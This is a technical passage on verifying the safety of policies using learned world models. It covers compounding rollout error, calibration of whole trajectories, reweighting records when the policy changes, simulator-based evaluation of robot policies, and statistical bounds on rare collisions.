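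If the error per step (ε) is 1 in 1,000, a proof that the vehicle collides in the model at most once in a million rounds of 1,000 steps guarantees only that the real collision probability per round is at most about 63%, which is useless. Keeping the distance at 1 in 1,000 over such a round requires an ε of about one in a million. The bound depends on the number of steps, so for a round of the same duration, a model that predicts ten times a second needs an ε ten times smaller than one that predicts once a second.

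This reasoning gives the (1 − ε)ⁿ in a footnote by Dalrymple and colleagues, for a model that is wrong with probability at most ε per step. We can make "wrong" precise by drawing the real next state and the modelled one together so that they differ as rarely as possible. The probability that they differ is then the total variation distance between their distributions. The two trajectories stay identical for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, and when they do, the real one meets the specification if the modelled one does. So if the policy fails in the model with probability δ, the real failure probability is at most δ + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound requires ε to hold at every state the vehicle reaches, which is a much stronger requirement than a small average calibration error.

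A related result in reinforcement learning, the simulation lemma, limits how far a policy's expected total reward in a model can be from its expected total reward in reality. It comes from Kearns and Singh's 2002 work on exploration. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are multiplied by a discount factor γ for each step of delay, the classical lemma limits the error from wrong transition probabilities to γε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the most probability the model can misplace in one step. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02, this limit is 198, although the total reward cannot exceed 100. Lobel and Parr explain that the usual proof adds another ε of misplaced probability at every step, so the total soon exceeds 1. Their overlap argument lowers the limit to 66.

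Lobel and Parr prove with a two-state example that no better bound is possible from ε alone. For the vehicle, suppose that at every step a hazard has probability ε of ending the trip in a collision, and that the model gives this event probability zero. The model then predicts no collisions, while the real probability of a collision over n steps is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from their result that improvements must come from how developers train the simulator, not from a tighter analysis of the same errors.

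### When the bound is too pessimistic

The worst case occurs only if errors never cancel or fade. For example, a model might give an oncoming car a 0.500 probability of turning left at each of 1,000 independent encounters, when the true probability is 0.501. The error per step is 0.001, as in the first row of the table, but the distance between the two distributions over all 1,000 encounters is only about 0.025. This distance is small because the expected number of left turns differs by only one, while the actual number typically varies by about 16.

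The log score reflects this difference. Its excess over the best possible score adds up over the steps of a trajectory. Here the excess is 0.000002 nats per encounter and 0.002 in total, so by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance is at most 0.032. For the omitted hazard the excess is infinite, because the model gave probability zero to something that happens.

The bound also uses the error at the worst state, although the vehicle may rarely be there. The real and modelled trajectories can only separate at states the vehicle visits, so the total distance is at most the sum of the expected errors along real trips. If the model is off by 0.05 at roundabouts and by 0.00001 elsewhere, and a round of 1,000 steps includes four steps at roundabouts, the sum is 0.21, while the formula with ε = 0.05 gives almost 1. The sum applies only to the policy that produced those trips, since another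 policy may spend more time at roundabouts.

Total variation distance also treats two trajectories one centimetre apart as completely different, even if they later meet again. Whether they meet again depends on the dynamics. A Lipschitz constant L means that two nearby states end up at most L times as far apart after one step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a result that an error of at most ε per step can grow to roughly ε·L^H/(L − 1) over H steps when L is above 1. With an error of one centimetre per step and L = 1.05, the total can reach about 26 metres after 100 steps. With L = 0.95, each step shrinks the earlier errors, and the total never exceeds 20 centimetres.

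Both kinds of behavior occur in learned models. *SmallWorlds* (2025) tested several world models in simple, isolated physical environments. One model, MoSim, had relatively low error over short horizons, but its error grew exponentially with rollout length. The errors of three others grew much less, possibly because these models gradually lost the details of the starting state and relied on what they had learned about the dynamics in general. On a task with a spinning object, the error fell at longer horizons, probably because the object comes to rest and becomes easy to predict.

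Developers often avoid long rollouts. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists limiting the horizon and returning regularly to observed evidence among the remedies for compounding error. Planning ten seconds ahead and then starting again from the sensors prevents a vehicle's position error from growing for half an hour, but it doesn't improve the bound on harm over the whole round. The round now contains 180 short rollouts, each with a distance of up to about 10ε, and their probabilities of harm add up, so the worst case is still about 1,800ε. Wang and colleagues similarly point out that a useful short rollout does not show that a safety condition holds over a long horizon.

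### Calibrated steps, wrong trips

A small ε at every state reached would guarantee a good rollout, but the one-step tests in the earlier sections mostly do not establish that ε is small at all of those states. Suppose one trip in ten takes place on an icy road, and the vehicle slips at every step of an icy trip and never on other trips. The model's state does not include ice, so the model draws ice afresh at each step with probability 0.1. Over many trips, 10% of steps end in a slip and the model always forecasts a 10% chance of one, so the reliability diagram is perfect and the ECE is zero.

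| Over a trip of five steps | Reality | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a slip at any given step | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average number of slips | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of at least one slip | 0.1 | 0.41 |
| Probability of five slips in a row | 0.1 | 0.00001 |

If the specification forbids any slip, the model overstates the risk by a factor of four, so the harm bound is safe but looser than necessary. The model understates the risk by a factor of 10,000 if a single slip is harmless but five in a row take the vehicle off the road. Correcting the one-step probabilities cannot fix either error, because they are already right on average.

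The accumulation bound does not apply with a small ε because the model's predictions can be far off after the first step. After one slip, the true probability of another is 1 and the model predicts 0.1, a distance of 0.9. After a step without a slip, the true probability is 0, so the distance is 0.1. Calibration averages over these two cases, and their errors cancel because they have opposite signs. Any influence that lasts longer than a step and is missing from the state can have this effect, such as worn tyres, a misaligned sensor or an aggressive driver in the next lane. A model with a memory of earlier steps could infer the ice from the first slip.

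### Tests that detect the icy road

An engineer can test calibration given the history by grouping one-step forecasts by what happened before them. In 1,000 trips of five steps, about 400 steps follow a slip. The model predicts about 40 slips among those steps, but the records contain 400. This is group-wise calibration with groups defined by the past. The test of independence between successive PITs works on the same principle.

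In theory, this kind of test is sufficient. The probability of a trajectory is the product of its one-step probabilities given everything before, so a model whose one-step probabilities are correct after every possible history gives every trajectory the correct probability. However, the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. With one yes-or-no event per step, there are more than a million possible histories after 20 steps, and an engineer can check only a few groups of them, such as "the last step was a slip" or "three hard stops in the last minute".

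Trajectory-level tests instead summarise each whole trip in one number and build a rank histogram from it, for example by ranking each real trip among nine simulated under the same policy. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, show that there are few restrictions on the number, which can be the trip's average, its variance, or a measure of how its parts depend on each other or how extreme it is. They recommend several simple summaries over one that tries to capture everything, because the histogram of a simple summary shows what is wrong with the forecast.

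On icy-road trips of 100 steps, the number of slips is enough. The simulated trips have about ten slips each and practically never none, while a real trip has either 0 or 100. Of 50 real trips, about 45 would therefore have the lowest rank, where a correct model would put about five. For a harm bound, three kinds of summary are especially useful:

- The extreme value over the trip, such as the smallest gap between the vehicle and any pedestrian.
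- The time to failure, such as the step at which the first slip occurs. A trip without a slip counts as later than any step, and the engineer breaks ties at random. In the model, 65% of trips have a slip within ten steps, whereas a real trip has one at the first step or never.
- The longest run, such as the largest number of consecutive slips.

The general-purpose rank, which counts how many trajectories in the pool lie at or below a given one at every step, works poorly here. Over 100 steps, hardly any trajectory stays below another throughout, so nearly all of them tie. Allen and colleagues note that breaking the ties at random then makes the histogram flat whatever the model's faults. *Assessing the Calibration of High-Dimensional Ensemble Forecasts Using Rank Histograms* (Thorarinsdottir, Scheuerer and Heinz, 2013) develops two replacements and applies them to forecast temperature trajectories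 at Berlin's Tegel airport. One averages the trajectory's rank over all steps. The other, band depth, measures how central a trajectory is. In a pool of ten, a trajectory with rank r at a given step scores (10 − r)(r − 1), which is 20 in the middle and 0 at either edge, and these scores are averaged over the steps. If the model's trajectories are too close together, the real one will have the lowest band depth too often.

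Simultaneous coverage, the share of real trips that stay inside a prediction band at every step, can be far below the coverage at single steps. Suppose the model gives a calibrated 95% interval for the vehicle's speed at each of 100 steps. Only 0.6% of trips stay inside the whole band if the errors at different steps are independent, but 95% do if all the misses fall on the same trips. The engineer can compare the share of real trips that stay inside the band with the share of the model's rollouts that do. A large difference shows that the model has the dependence between steps wrong.

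Conformal prediction can also produce a band for whole trips. The engineer finds the largest error at any step of each held-out trip, measured in units of the model's stated spread. A high quantile of these errors then sets the width of the band. A band that covers 90% of new trips from the same conditions needs at least nine held-out trips. Giving each of the 100 steps its own 99.9% interval would guarantee the same coverage but needs at least 999.

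The main drawback of trajectory-level tests is that they need a lot of data. A hundred trips of 1,000 steps contain 100,000 one-step forecasts but only 100 longest runs, one per trip. Testing many summaries on the same trips also raises the chance of a false alarm. Allen and colleagues discuss corrections for this, as well as e-values, which let an evaluator keep testing as new trips arrive.

### The uncertainty of a robot simulator

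Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested how reliable a learned simulator's uncertainty estimates are over long rollouts. The simulator, RWM-U, extends Li, Krause and Hutter's Robotic World Model, a neural network that learns to predict the movements of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. RWM-U has an ensemble of five predictors, and the spread of their predictions, σ, is the estimate of the simulator's error. A policy training in the simulator receives a lower reward where the five predictions differ, which discourages it from exploiting states that the simulator predicts poorly.

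Singh used the published model and its published data, ten episodes of 20 seconds recorded at 50 steps per second. They yield 20 trajectories of 400 steps that do not overlap. The simulator sees the real states for the first 32 steps of each and then predicts from its own output. If the errors were normal with standard deviation σ, 68% of them would lie within one σ. Rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds, are the length that the method uses for training policies, and over these Singh measured:

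| Model and type of rollout | Errors within one σ | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Published model, as released | 4.6% | 20 |
| Published model, each predictor rolled out separately | 33% | 20 |
| Five separately trained models, rolled out separately | 60% | 4 |

Coverage was already poor at the first step, at 16%. Singh calculated that reaching 68% coverage would require multiplying σ by 6.6 at one step, 31 over 100 steps and 42 over 368 steps.

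Calibration declines over longer rollouts mainly because the released code averages the five predictions after each step and feeds the average back to all five. They therefore always start from the same state, and their spread reflects only their disagreement about the latest step, while the error accumulates from the beginning. When each predictor continues from its own output, the trajectories drift apart and the spread grows. This closed about three quarters of the gap between spread and error on a logarithmic scale. Some of the gap remains because 89% of each predictor's parameters are shared with the others, so the five tend to make the same mistakes. An ensemble also cannot reveal an error that all its members share, such as the one five models would make on the icy road if they all lacked ice in their state.

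Each predictor also outputs a variance, which RWM-U reports but does not use in the reward. At one step, the predicted standard deviation was 1,827 times smaller than the error. Singh traced this to the training loss. The code draws a sample from the predicted distribution and takes its squared error, which on average equals the squared error of the mean plus the variance. A forecast with zero variance minimises this loss, which is the improper score that Gneiting and Raftery criticised. In a test on artificial data with known noise, the predicted standard deviation was 22 times too small under this loss and almost exactly right under the logarithmic score.

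The ensemble's spread was nevertheless good at showing where the model was more likely to be wrong. Over 100 steps, the rank correlation between spread and error was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Spread also predicted the error better than the number of steps since the start of the rollout did. A developer can use such a signal to end a rollout early or to flag a doubtful case for human review. But a verifier needs to know how large the error is, which the ranking does not show.

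Singh then tried to correct σ by multiplying it by a separate factor at each horizon, since the shortfall grows with the length of the rollout. With factors fitted on nine episodes and tested on the tenth, coverage at one σ came within ten points of 68% at every horizon. Because the errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution, coverage at two σ was still 84% over 100 steps instead of 95%, so errors beyond two σ were about three times as common as they should be. A harm bound usually depends on these large errors, so correcting the middle of the distribution is not enough. The evidence was also weaker on episodes that the models had not seen in training. Coverage at one σ averaged 67% over all these episodes, but only 72 of 180 individual cases met the calibration rule Singh had fixed in advance.

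The study covers only 20 trajectories of one robot with one gait on flat ground. Nobody recorded which data the published model had trained on, so its errors on new data could be larger. RWM-U does not claim to provide calibrated intervals. Singh trained no policy, so the study does not show whether the miscalibration leads to worse behavior. The percentages pool single errors over trajectories, steps and 45 state variables and do not measure simultaneous coverage, so even 68% would not have shown that the simulator predicts whole trajectories correctly.

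Singh's other experiment bears more directly on one-step tests. Singh trained some models to predict the next step from real states and others to predict several steps from their own output (rollouts), holding out each of the ten episodes once. Over 368 steps, the models trained on single steps had 5.9 times the error of those trained on rollouts, and they did worse on every episode. In one-step predictions on short windows they did slightly better, but on only six of the ten episodes. An engineer who chose between the two kinds of model by one-step accuracy could well pick the one that is much less accurate in a long simulation.

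Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, found a similar reversal with about six million recorded steps from the same type of robot. A model trained mostly on eight-step rollouts had the lowest error on 32-step forecasts (0.274 on a normalised scale) but the highest on 160-step forecasts (0.458). A model trained only on 32-step rollouts had an error of 0.314 at 32 steps and 0.429 at 160. The model with the lowest error at 160 steps (0.389) started with short rollouts and lengthened them as its uncertainty fell. These figures measure accuracy, not calibration, but they come from far more data than Singh had.

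### Patient records

A hospital model is an example of how the probabilities themselves can drift. *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network on hospital records divided into six-hour steps. The state contains vital signs, laboratory results and demographic data, and the actions are five classes of medication, such as antibiotics and sedatives. The network compresses the state into 128 numbers and predicts how they change. Separate classifiers then convert the predicted numbers into the probability of an outcome such as sepsis or admission to intensive care.

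Lee and colleagues corrected these probabilities with a curve fitted to validation patients, then measured the ECE on other patients for rollouts of one to ten steps (up to two and a half days). The ECE generally rose with the length of the rollout, although the reliability curves stayed broadly close to the diagonal. The ranking of patients worsened only a little and, as with the robot, was less affected than the probabilities themselves. On a standard measure of how well the scores pick out the patients who have the outcome, the predicted states did as well as the observed ones for admission to intensive care (0.410 for both) and slightly worse for sepsis (0.307 against 0.321).

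Several things limit this result. The network gives a single prediction, not a distribution, so the miscalibration belongs to the combination of network, classifier and correction curve. The paper is unclear about whether Lee and colleagues fitted one curve for all horizons or a new one for each. Fitting one per horizon might remove much of the drift, but if they already did that, the drift is harder to repair. Fewer patients remain in hospital at longer horizons, which by itself raises a binned ECE, though this effect is probably small with about 30,000 test patients.

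Checking the ECE at each horizon separately would also miss an error like the one on the icy road. A model's predicted risk of low blood pressure could be calibrated at 12, 18 and 24 hours even if the model greatly underestimated how often a patient's blood pressure is low at all three times.

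## Is the model still calibrated under the policy being verified?

Engineers usually test a world model on records that one policy produced and then want a guarantee about another. If human drivers made the 10,000 trips on which the 2% model was right on average, the model is calibrated for those drivers, but it is wrong by a factor of three for a policy that makes half its trips at night, even though the roads, the vehicle and the model are the same.

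Calibration therefore depends on both the model and the distribution of situations, which the policy affects. The harm inequality also applies to one policy at a time, so a small total variation distance on the drivers' trips does not bound the distance under the new policy.

### How a planner finds the model's errors

An optimised policy tends to visit situations in which the model understates the risk, although a new policy could happen to visit ones in which the model overstates it. This is because an optimised policy chooses actions that look good in the model, and an action can look good because it is good or because the model is wrong about it.

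Suppose the vehicle can cross a junction in 50 ways, each with a true slip probability of 2%, and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. If drivers choose among the 50 ways at random, the model's average estimate is right and its ECE is only about 0.4 percentage points. But if a planner always picks the way with the lowest estimated risk, that estimate will typically be about 0.9%, less than half the true risk of 2%. With 1,000 ways to choose from, it falls to about 0.4%, so the model understates the risk more when the planner searches more options.

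Training a policy inside the model has the same effect, because training compares a very large number of variants of the policy. An engineer can record trips under the trained policy and use them to correct the model. But a policy retrained in the corrected model will favor the remaining errors, so the engineer has to repeat the check after every retraining.

### Reweighting the records

The engineer can still get the right stop rate for the new policy from the drivers' records, without any new trips. Each recorded trip is weighted by how often the new policy would produce it, relative to how often the drivers did. Night trips go from a tenth of all trips to a half, so each gets a weight of 5. Day trips go from nine tenths to a half, so each gets a weight of 0.56. The 110 stops at night then count as 550 and the 90 stops by day as 50, for a total of 600 stops in 10,000 trips, or 6%.

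The reweighted figure is less precise. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision. Here it is 3,600, because most of the estimate comes from the 1,000 night trips.

In general, each record consists of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. Let d(s) be the state occupancy, the share of time that a policy spends in state s, and π(a | s) the probability that it chooses action a there. The weight is

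$$w(s,a)=\frac{d_{\text{new}}(s)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)}{d_{\text{old}}(s)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)}=\frac{d_{\text{new}}(s)}{d_{\text{old}}(s)}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}$$

The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) cancels out of the weight if it is the same under both policies. The weight then depends only on what the engineer knows before the outcome. For example, if the new policy is in night traffic five times as often as the drivers were, and brakes late in 30% of its stops there compared with 10% for the drivers, each recorded late stop at night gets a weight of 5 × 3 = 15.

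The action term is easy to compute if both policies are programs that output probabilities. For human drivers, the engineer has to estimate the probabilities. The occupancy term always has to be estimated, which can be done with a classifier. The engineer mixes equal numbers of situations from the old and new policies and trains the classifier to tell which policy each came from. If the classifier gives a situation a 75% probability of coming from the new policy, the estimated ratio is 0.75/0.25, or 3.

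This requires data on situations the new policy actually reached, but not on their outcomes. Having the new policy propose actions while a human drives supplies only the action term, because the human still determines where the vehicle goes.

### Prediction intervals for a new policy

Reweighting also corrects conformal prediction, which sets the margin around a forecast from the errors on held-out records. In the earlier stopping-distance example, a margin of 0.97 metres covered 90% of stops when a tenth of them were at night, but it covers only 72% when half of them are.

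Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, sorts the errors as before but gives each one a weight. The margin is the error at which the running total of the weights reaches 90% of their sum. That sum includes the weight of the new stop, whose error is treated as infinitely large because it is not yet known. For the half-night policy the margin becomes 1.92 metres, which covers 90% of all stops but still only 80% of those at night, because the guarantee is an average over all stops.

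The margin is infinite if a new situation has a large weight and there are few records. With 99 records of weight 1 and a new stop of weight 15, the new stop makes up 13% of the total weight. The records make up only 87%, so no finite margin reaches 90%. An infinite margin is a warning that the records contain too little about situations of that kind.

An error in the weights lowers the coverage by a limited amount, as Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, prove. Let D be the true distribution of situations and outcomes under the new policy, and D̂ the distribution that the estimated weights ŵ imply. For a target miss rate α,

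$$\text{coverage}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\mathrm{TV}(D,\hat D)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\,|w-\hat w|$$

The weighted method is exactly valid for D̂. Coverage is an event, so replacing D̂ with D changes its probability by at most the total variation distance between them. The harm inequality uses the same step.

### A test on robot data

Mittal and Gupta tested the method on a published world model for a robot arm, which they left unchanged. The model predicts the visual features of the next camera frame from two earlier frames and the arm's movement. They used 192 real transitions from 15 episodes of picking, pushing and folding. The model's error increased with the size of the movement (correlation 0.80).

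They then created an "old" distribution that draws small movements more often and a "new" one that draws large movements more often. At the strongest setting, the weights ranged from 0.05 to 20. Each run used 500 calibration records and 10,000 test records. The table gives averages over 50 runs for intervals that should cover 90%.

| Total variation distance, old to new | Coverage, ordinary method | Coverage, true weights | Coverage, weights from a classifier | Effective sample size |
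|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 25% | 81.6% | 90.5% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 46% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 175 |
| 64% | 55.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

The repair increased the average margin by only 8%. Practitioners often cap large weights to make an estimate more stable. Here, a cap of 5 raised the effective sample size from 73 to 125, but it also moved the implied distribution 19 points from the correct one, and coverage fell to 83.8%.

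The test favored the method in several ways. Mittal and Gupta imposed the shift by resampling the same 192 transitions, without running a new policy on a robot. The two distributions therefore overlapped completely, the dynamics were identical under both, and the calibration and test records came from one small pool. The classifier also received the feature that defined the shift. The experiment shows how badly ordinary calibration can fail and that the arithmetic of the repair works. How well an engineer could estimate the weights for a real policy change remains open.

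The guarantee is also weaker when nobody knows the true weights. Mittal and Gupta could calculate the distance between D and D̂ exactly, which guaranteed 89.1% coverage at the strongest shift. Their alternative bound uses the excess of the classifier's log score over the best possible log score, and it guaranteed only 66.5%. In practice that excess is also unknown, for the same reason that a log score cannot certify a world model. The engineer needs further assumptions to bound it.

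### Where reweighting fails

Reweighting cannot make up for situations or actions that are missing from the old policy's data. If the recorded drivers never used a steep lane and the new policy takes it on 5% of trips, there are no records of that lane to reweight. The distance between D and D̂ is then at least 0.05, and the guarantee for a 90% interval drops to 85% or less. Losing five points may be tolerable for an interval, but it makes a harm bound of 1 in 1,000 useless. Overlap also fails when a policy always chooses one exact steering angle, since the recorded drivers will almost never have chosen that angle.

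Long horizons shrink the effective sample size even when the policies overlap and are similar, because the weight of a whole trajectory is the product of the action terms at each step. Suppose that at every step the drivers choose between two actions with equal probability, while the new policy chooses them with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8, and the average squared weight grows by 4% per step. After 100 steps, 10,000 recorded trips have an effective sample size of about 200. After 235 steps, it is about 1. Using the occupancy term avoids the product but checks calibration only for single steps, and a model that is calibrated at each step can still predict whole trips incorrectly.

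The cancellation in the formula also requires the world to respond the same way under both policies. New tyres or a first winter change the response, and a variable missing from the records can too. If drivers brake gently when they see ice that no sensor detects, gentle braking coincides with long stopping distances in the records. A new policy that brakes gently everywhere would stop much sooner on dry roads than those records suggest, and no weight based on the recorded state and action corrects this.

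People who adapt to the vehicle are a harder case because the policy itself changes their behavior. Pedestrians may learn that the vehicle always yields and start to step out in front of it. Records from before deployment cannot contain this behavior, and records from the first weeks may miss it if people take months to learn.

### Remedies and their costs

Staged deployment lets the operator observe what happens under the new policy instead of inferring it. The operator runs the policy on a few vehicles or quiet routes, checks the model against the outcomes, and then expands. This takes time and involves some exposure to an unverified policy. A safety driver reduces the exposure, but the data then reflect the combined behavior of the policy and the driver.

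If each stage changes the policy only slightly, the increase in the harm rate can be bounded without relying on the model. If no trajectory is more than twice as likely under the new policy as under the old one, and the world responds as before, then no event is more than twice as likely, so the harm rate can at most double in one stage. This limit applies to the whole trip, so over 1,000 steps, a policy that differs at every step could raise the probability of an action by a factor of only about 1.0007 each time. In practice, a stage can therefore change only a few decisions per trip.

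Deliberate exploration creates overlap in advance. If the recording policy chooses every permitted action at least 5% of the time, no action term exceeds 20 at a single step. Exploration makes trips worse, and on a public road the operator cannot explore the actions that matter most for harm. The operator can try those actions on a test track, but surfaces and people there respond differently from those on the street.

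A monitor checks during operation whether the vehicle is still in situations like the validated ones, and makes it stop or hand over control if not. The classifier that estimates the weights could serve as the monitor. The main drawback is false alarms. A monitor that raises a false alarm in 1% of one-second steps would interrupt a half-hour round about 18 times. Ensemble disagreement, the signal in the robot simulator that Singh tested, misses errors that all members share. A monitor that checks only situations also cannot detect a change in how the world responds, so the operator has to keep comparing predictions with outcomes.

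For states that remain unvisited, a verifier can assume the worst, that every trip entering one ends in harm. If the harm probability inside the validated domain is at most 1 in 10,000 and 1 trip in 200 leaves that domain, the bound is 0.0001 + 0.005, or about 1 in 200. This bound is safe, but to lower it the operator must either keep the vehicle inside the domain, which means refusing some deliveries, or collect records outside it. A milder version allows a set of distributions in unvisited states instead of assuming certain harm. The rate at which trips leave the domain also needs real evidence under the new policy, since the model may be wrong about it.

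### Judging policies inside a learned simulator

Robot developers use learned world models in place of real trials. They run a policy in the model and take the share of successful rollouts as an estimate of the policy's real success rate. Comparing estimated and real success rates for several policies directly tests whether the model's probabilities hold when the policy changes.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, compared world-model and simulator outcomes for four robot policies on three two-armed tasks. They ran 240 episodes in RoboTwin, a conventional physics simulator that served as the reference, and gave each world model the opening view and the policy's actions. Human judges decided whether each generated video showed a success. Ctrl-World, the one competing model in this test, showed success in 26 of the 144 episodes that failed in RoboTwin and failure in 13 of the 96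 that succeeded, so it overstated the overall success rate by 5.4 percentage points. The excess came mostly from weak policies. A line fitted to Ctrl-World's success rates against RoboTwin's gives an estimate of about 9% for a policy that never succeeds and about 100% for one that always does.

Li and colleagues' own model overstated the success rate by only 0.4 points, with 12 false successes and 11 missed ones. They had trained it further on altered versions of recorded actions, rewarding it for videos without visible physical errors, such as an object rising after a missed grasp. The bias was near zero partly because the two kinds of error cancelled out, as the model was wrong in about 10% of the episodes.

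The optimism probably comes from policy shift in the training data. Demonstrators mostly succeed, so a model trained on their records has few failures to learn from. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) changed successful actions so that they should fail, for example by loosening the grip or releasing an object early. Six model configurations that take raw motor commands predicted the failure in only 13% to 49% of cases. Further training on one robot's mostly successful demonstrations raised one of these models' task completion score under normal actions from 14 to 92, but reduced the share of failures it predicted from 49% to 23%.

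Automated judges can also bias scores upward. In about 100 rollouts from *RoboWorld* (2026), a language model scored the videos about one point higher on average than humans did, and sometimes reported success when nothing in the scene had moved.

World models do not always err in the same direction. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) let policies act on the generated images, so an early error in the video could change every later action. In one task from LIBERO, another conventional simulator, turning a book by ten degrees lowered a policy's success rate from 100% to 70%, but its success rate was 0% at both angles in three world models. Such pessimism is safer than optimism for a harm bound, but it makes the world model useless for telling good policies from bad ones.

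The same benchmark contains 60 pairs of nearby RoboTwin scenes between which a policy's success rate changes sharply. The seven world models understated the change in 400 of 420 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues selected pairs with large changes, which almost any imperfect model will understate, so this count makes the models look worse than they are. Their frequent errors about the direction of the change are more telling. When an object's position changed, the best model identified the scene with the lower success rate in 69% of cases, whereas a second run of the reference simulator did so every time.

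### High correlations with real robots

Comparisons with real robots often look better. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six policies over 90 matched sessions, and *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.88 with 20 real trials per policy. In the RoboTwin part of WorldFailBench, the best of seven models reached only 0.60 and the others at most 0.26, although a repeat of the reference reached 0.94. The measures differ because Zhang and colleagues correlate five policies within each task and average over tasks, which is harder than ranking policies by their overall rate.

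Feedback from the world model to the policy may matter too. The world model in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* received each policy's action sequence and, as in DreamTrue, did not have to provide images for the policy to act on. A policy that never reacts to the model's output cannot exploit its errors. The four policies in DreamTrue's test were also published checkpoints that nobody had optimised inside either world model. Optimism could well be larger for a policy that had been optimised that way.

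A simulator can also be poorly calibrated when its success rates correlate highly with real ones. If four policies succeed in 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of real trials and the simulator gives 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the correlation is exactly 1, but the simulator understates the best policy's failure rate by a factor of three. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found a similar pattern. Both of its world models made tasks easier for the policies than they were in reality, though the one with extra training better preserved the differences between policies. The size of the gap is uncertain because the paper used five real rollouts for each policy and task. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also focuses mainly on ranking. It compared generated rollouts with real robot runs on eight tasks and found that a simulator's usefulness for evaluating policies depended more on following actions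 faithfully over long rollouts than on producing realistic images, so a convincing video is weak evidence of a correct outcome.

WorldFailBench tested six world models on real humanoid robots, with two tasks and four policies each. The models' average error in the rates of planning and execution failures ranged from 9 to 24 percentage points. Two runs of the RoboTwin reference differed by about 6 points on the same measure, so the best models came fairly close to chance variation. Even errors of a few points are far too large for a harm bound of 1 in 1,000.

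A simulator that gets the frequencies of outcomes wrong can still help find hazards. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used a video model to search for situations in which robot policies behaved unsafely, then reproduced some of those behaviors on real robots. Reproducing a hazard on a real robot confirms it, whatever probability the simulator gave it. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, because an optimistic simulator may show success where the robot would fail.

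## How much data does it take to check a rare-event probability?

Harm bounds are usually so small that the records contain few collisions or none. Suppose the delivery vehicle has made n trips without a collision. If every trip independently has collision probability p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. An engineer can rule out every value of p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The largest value that remains satisfies

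$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is approximately −p when p is small, and −ln 0.05 is 2.996. The 95% upper bound after n trials without the event is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A harm bound of one in a million per trip requires about 3 million independent trips without a collision at 95% confidence, and 4.6 million at 99%. At 20 trips a day, one vehicle would take about 410 years to make 3 million trips. Counting one-second steps instead of trips does not help, because the bound per step has to be multiplied by the number of steps in a trip.

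Dalrymple and colleagues write that if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is "probably" less than one in a million miles. If the rate were exactly one in a million, the vehicle would still have a 37% (1/e) chance of driving a million miles without a failure, so the record supports their bound with only 63% confidence. The 95% upper bound is about three failures per million miles. A confidence of 63% justifies "probably", but few safety cases would accept it.

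Even a vehicle that meets the bound can also be likely to fail a test that allows no collisions. A vehicle with a true rate of one collision in 2 million trips is twice as safe as the bound requires, but has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million trips without a collision. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about one collision in 58 million trips.

### When some collisions occur

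If the vehicle has collided k times in n trips, the engineer can use the Clopper-Pearson interval. Its upper limit p_U is the rate at which k or fewer collisions would have a probability of only 5%, and its lower limit p_L is the rate at which k or more would:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.05,\qquad \sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.05$$

Each limit holds with 95% confidence, and when k = 0 the upper limit gives the rule of three. A two-sided 95% interval uses 0.025 in place of 0.05. The method is called exact because it guarantees at least the stated confidence at any sample size, although the limits are usually somewhat looser than necessary because counts are whole numbers.

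| Collisions observed | 95% upper limit on the rate | Trips needed to support 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 7.8 million |
| 12 | 19.4/n | 19.4 million |

A longer test that tolerates some collisions is more likely to pass a good vehicle. The vehicle with a rate of one in 2 million has an 82% chance of colliding at most 12 times in 19.4 million trips. As with any ordinary significance test, the engineer must fix the test's length in advance.

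### Refuting costs less than confirming

Suppose the world model gives a collision probability of 1 in 1,000,000 per trip, but the true probability is 1 in 10,000. The vehicle then has a 95% chance of colliding at least once in 30,000 trips. If the model were right, that chance would be 3%. A single collision is therefore evidence against the model, and two would be strong evidence, since the model gives that outcome a probability of about 1 in 2,000.

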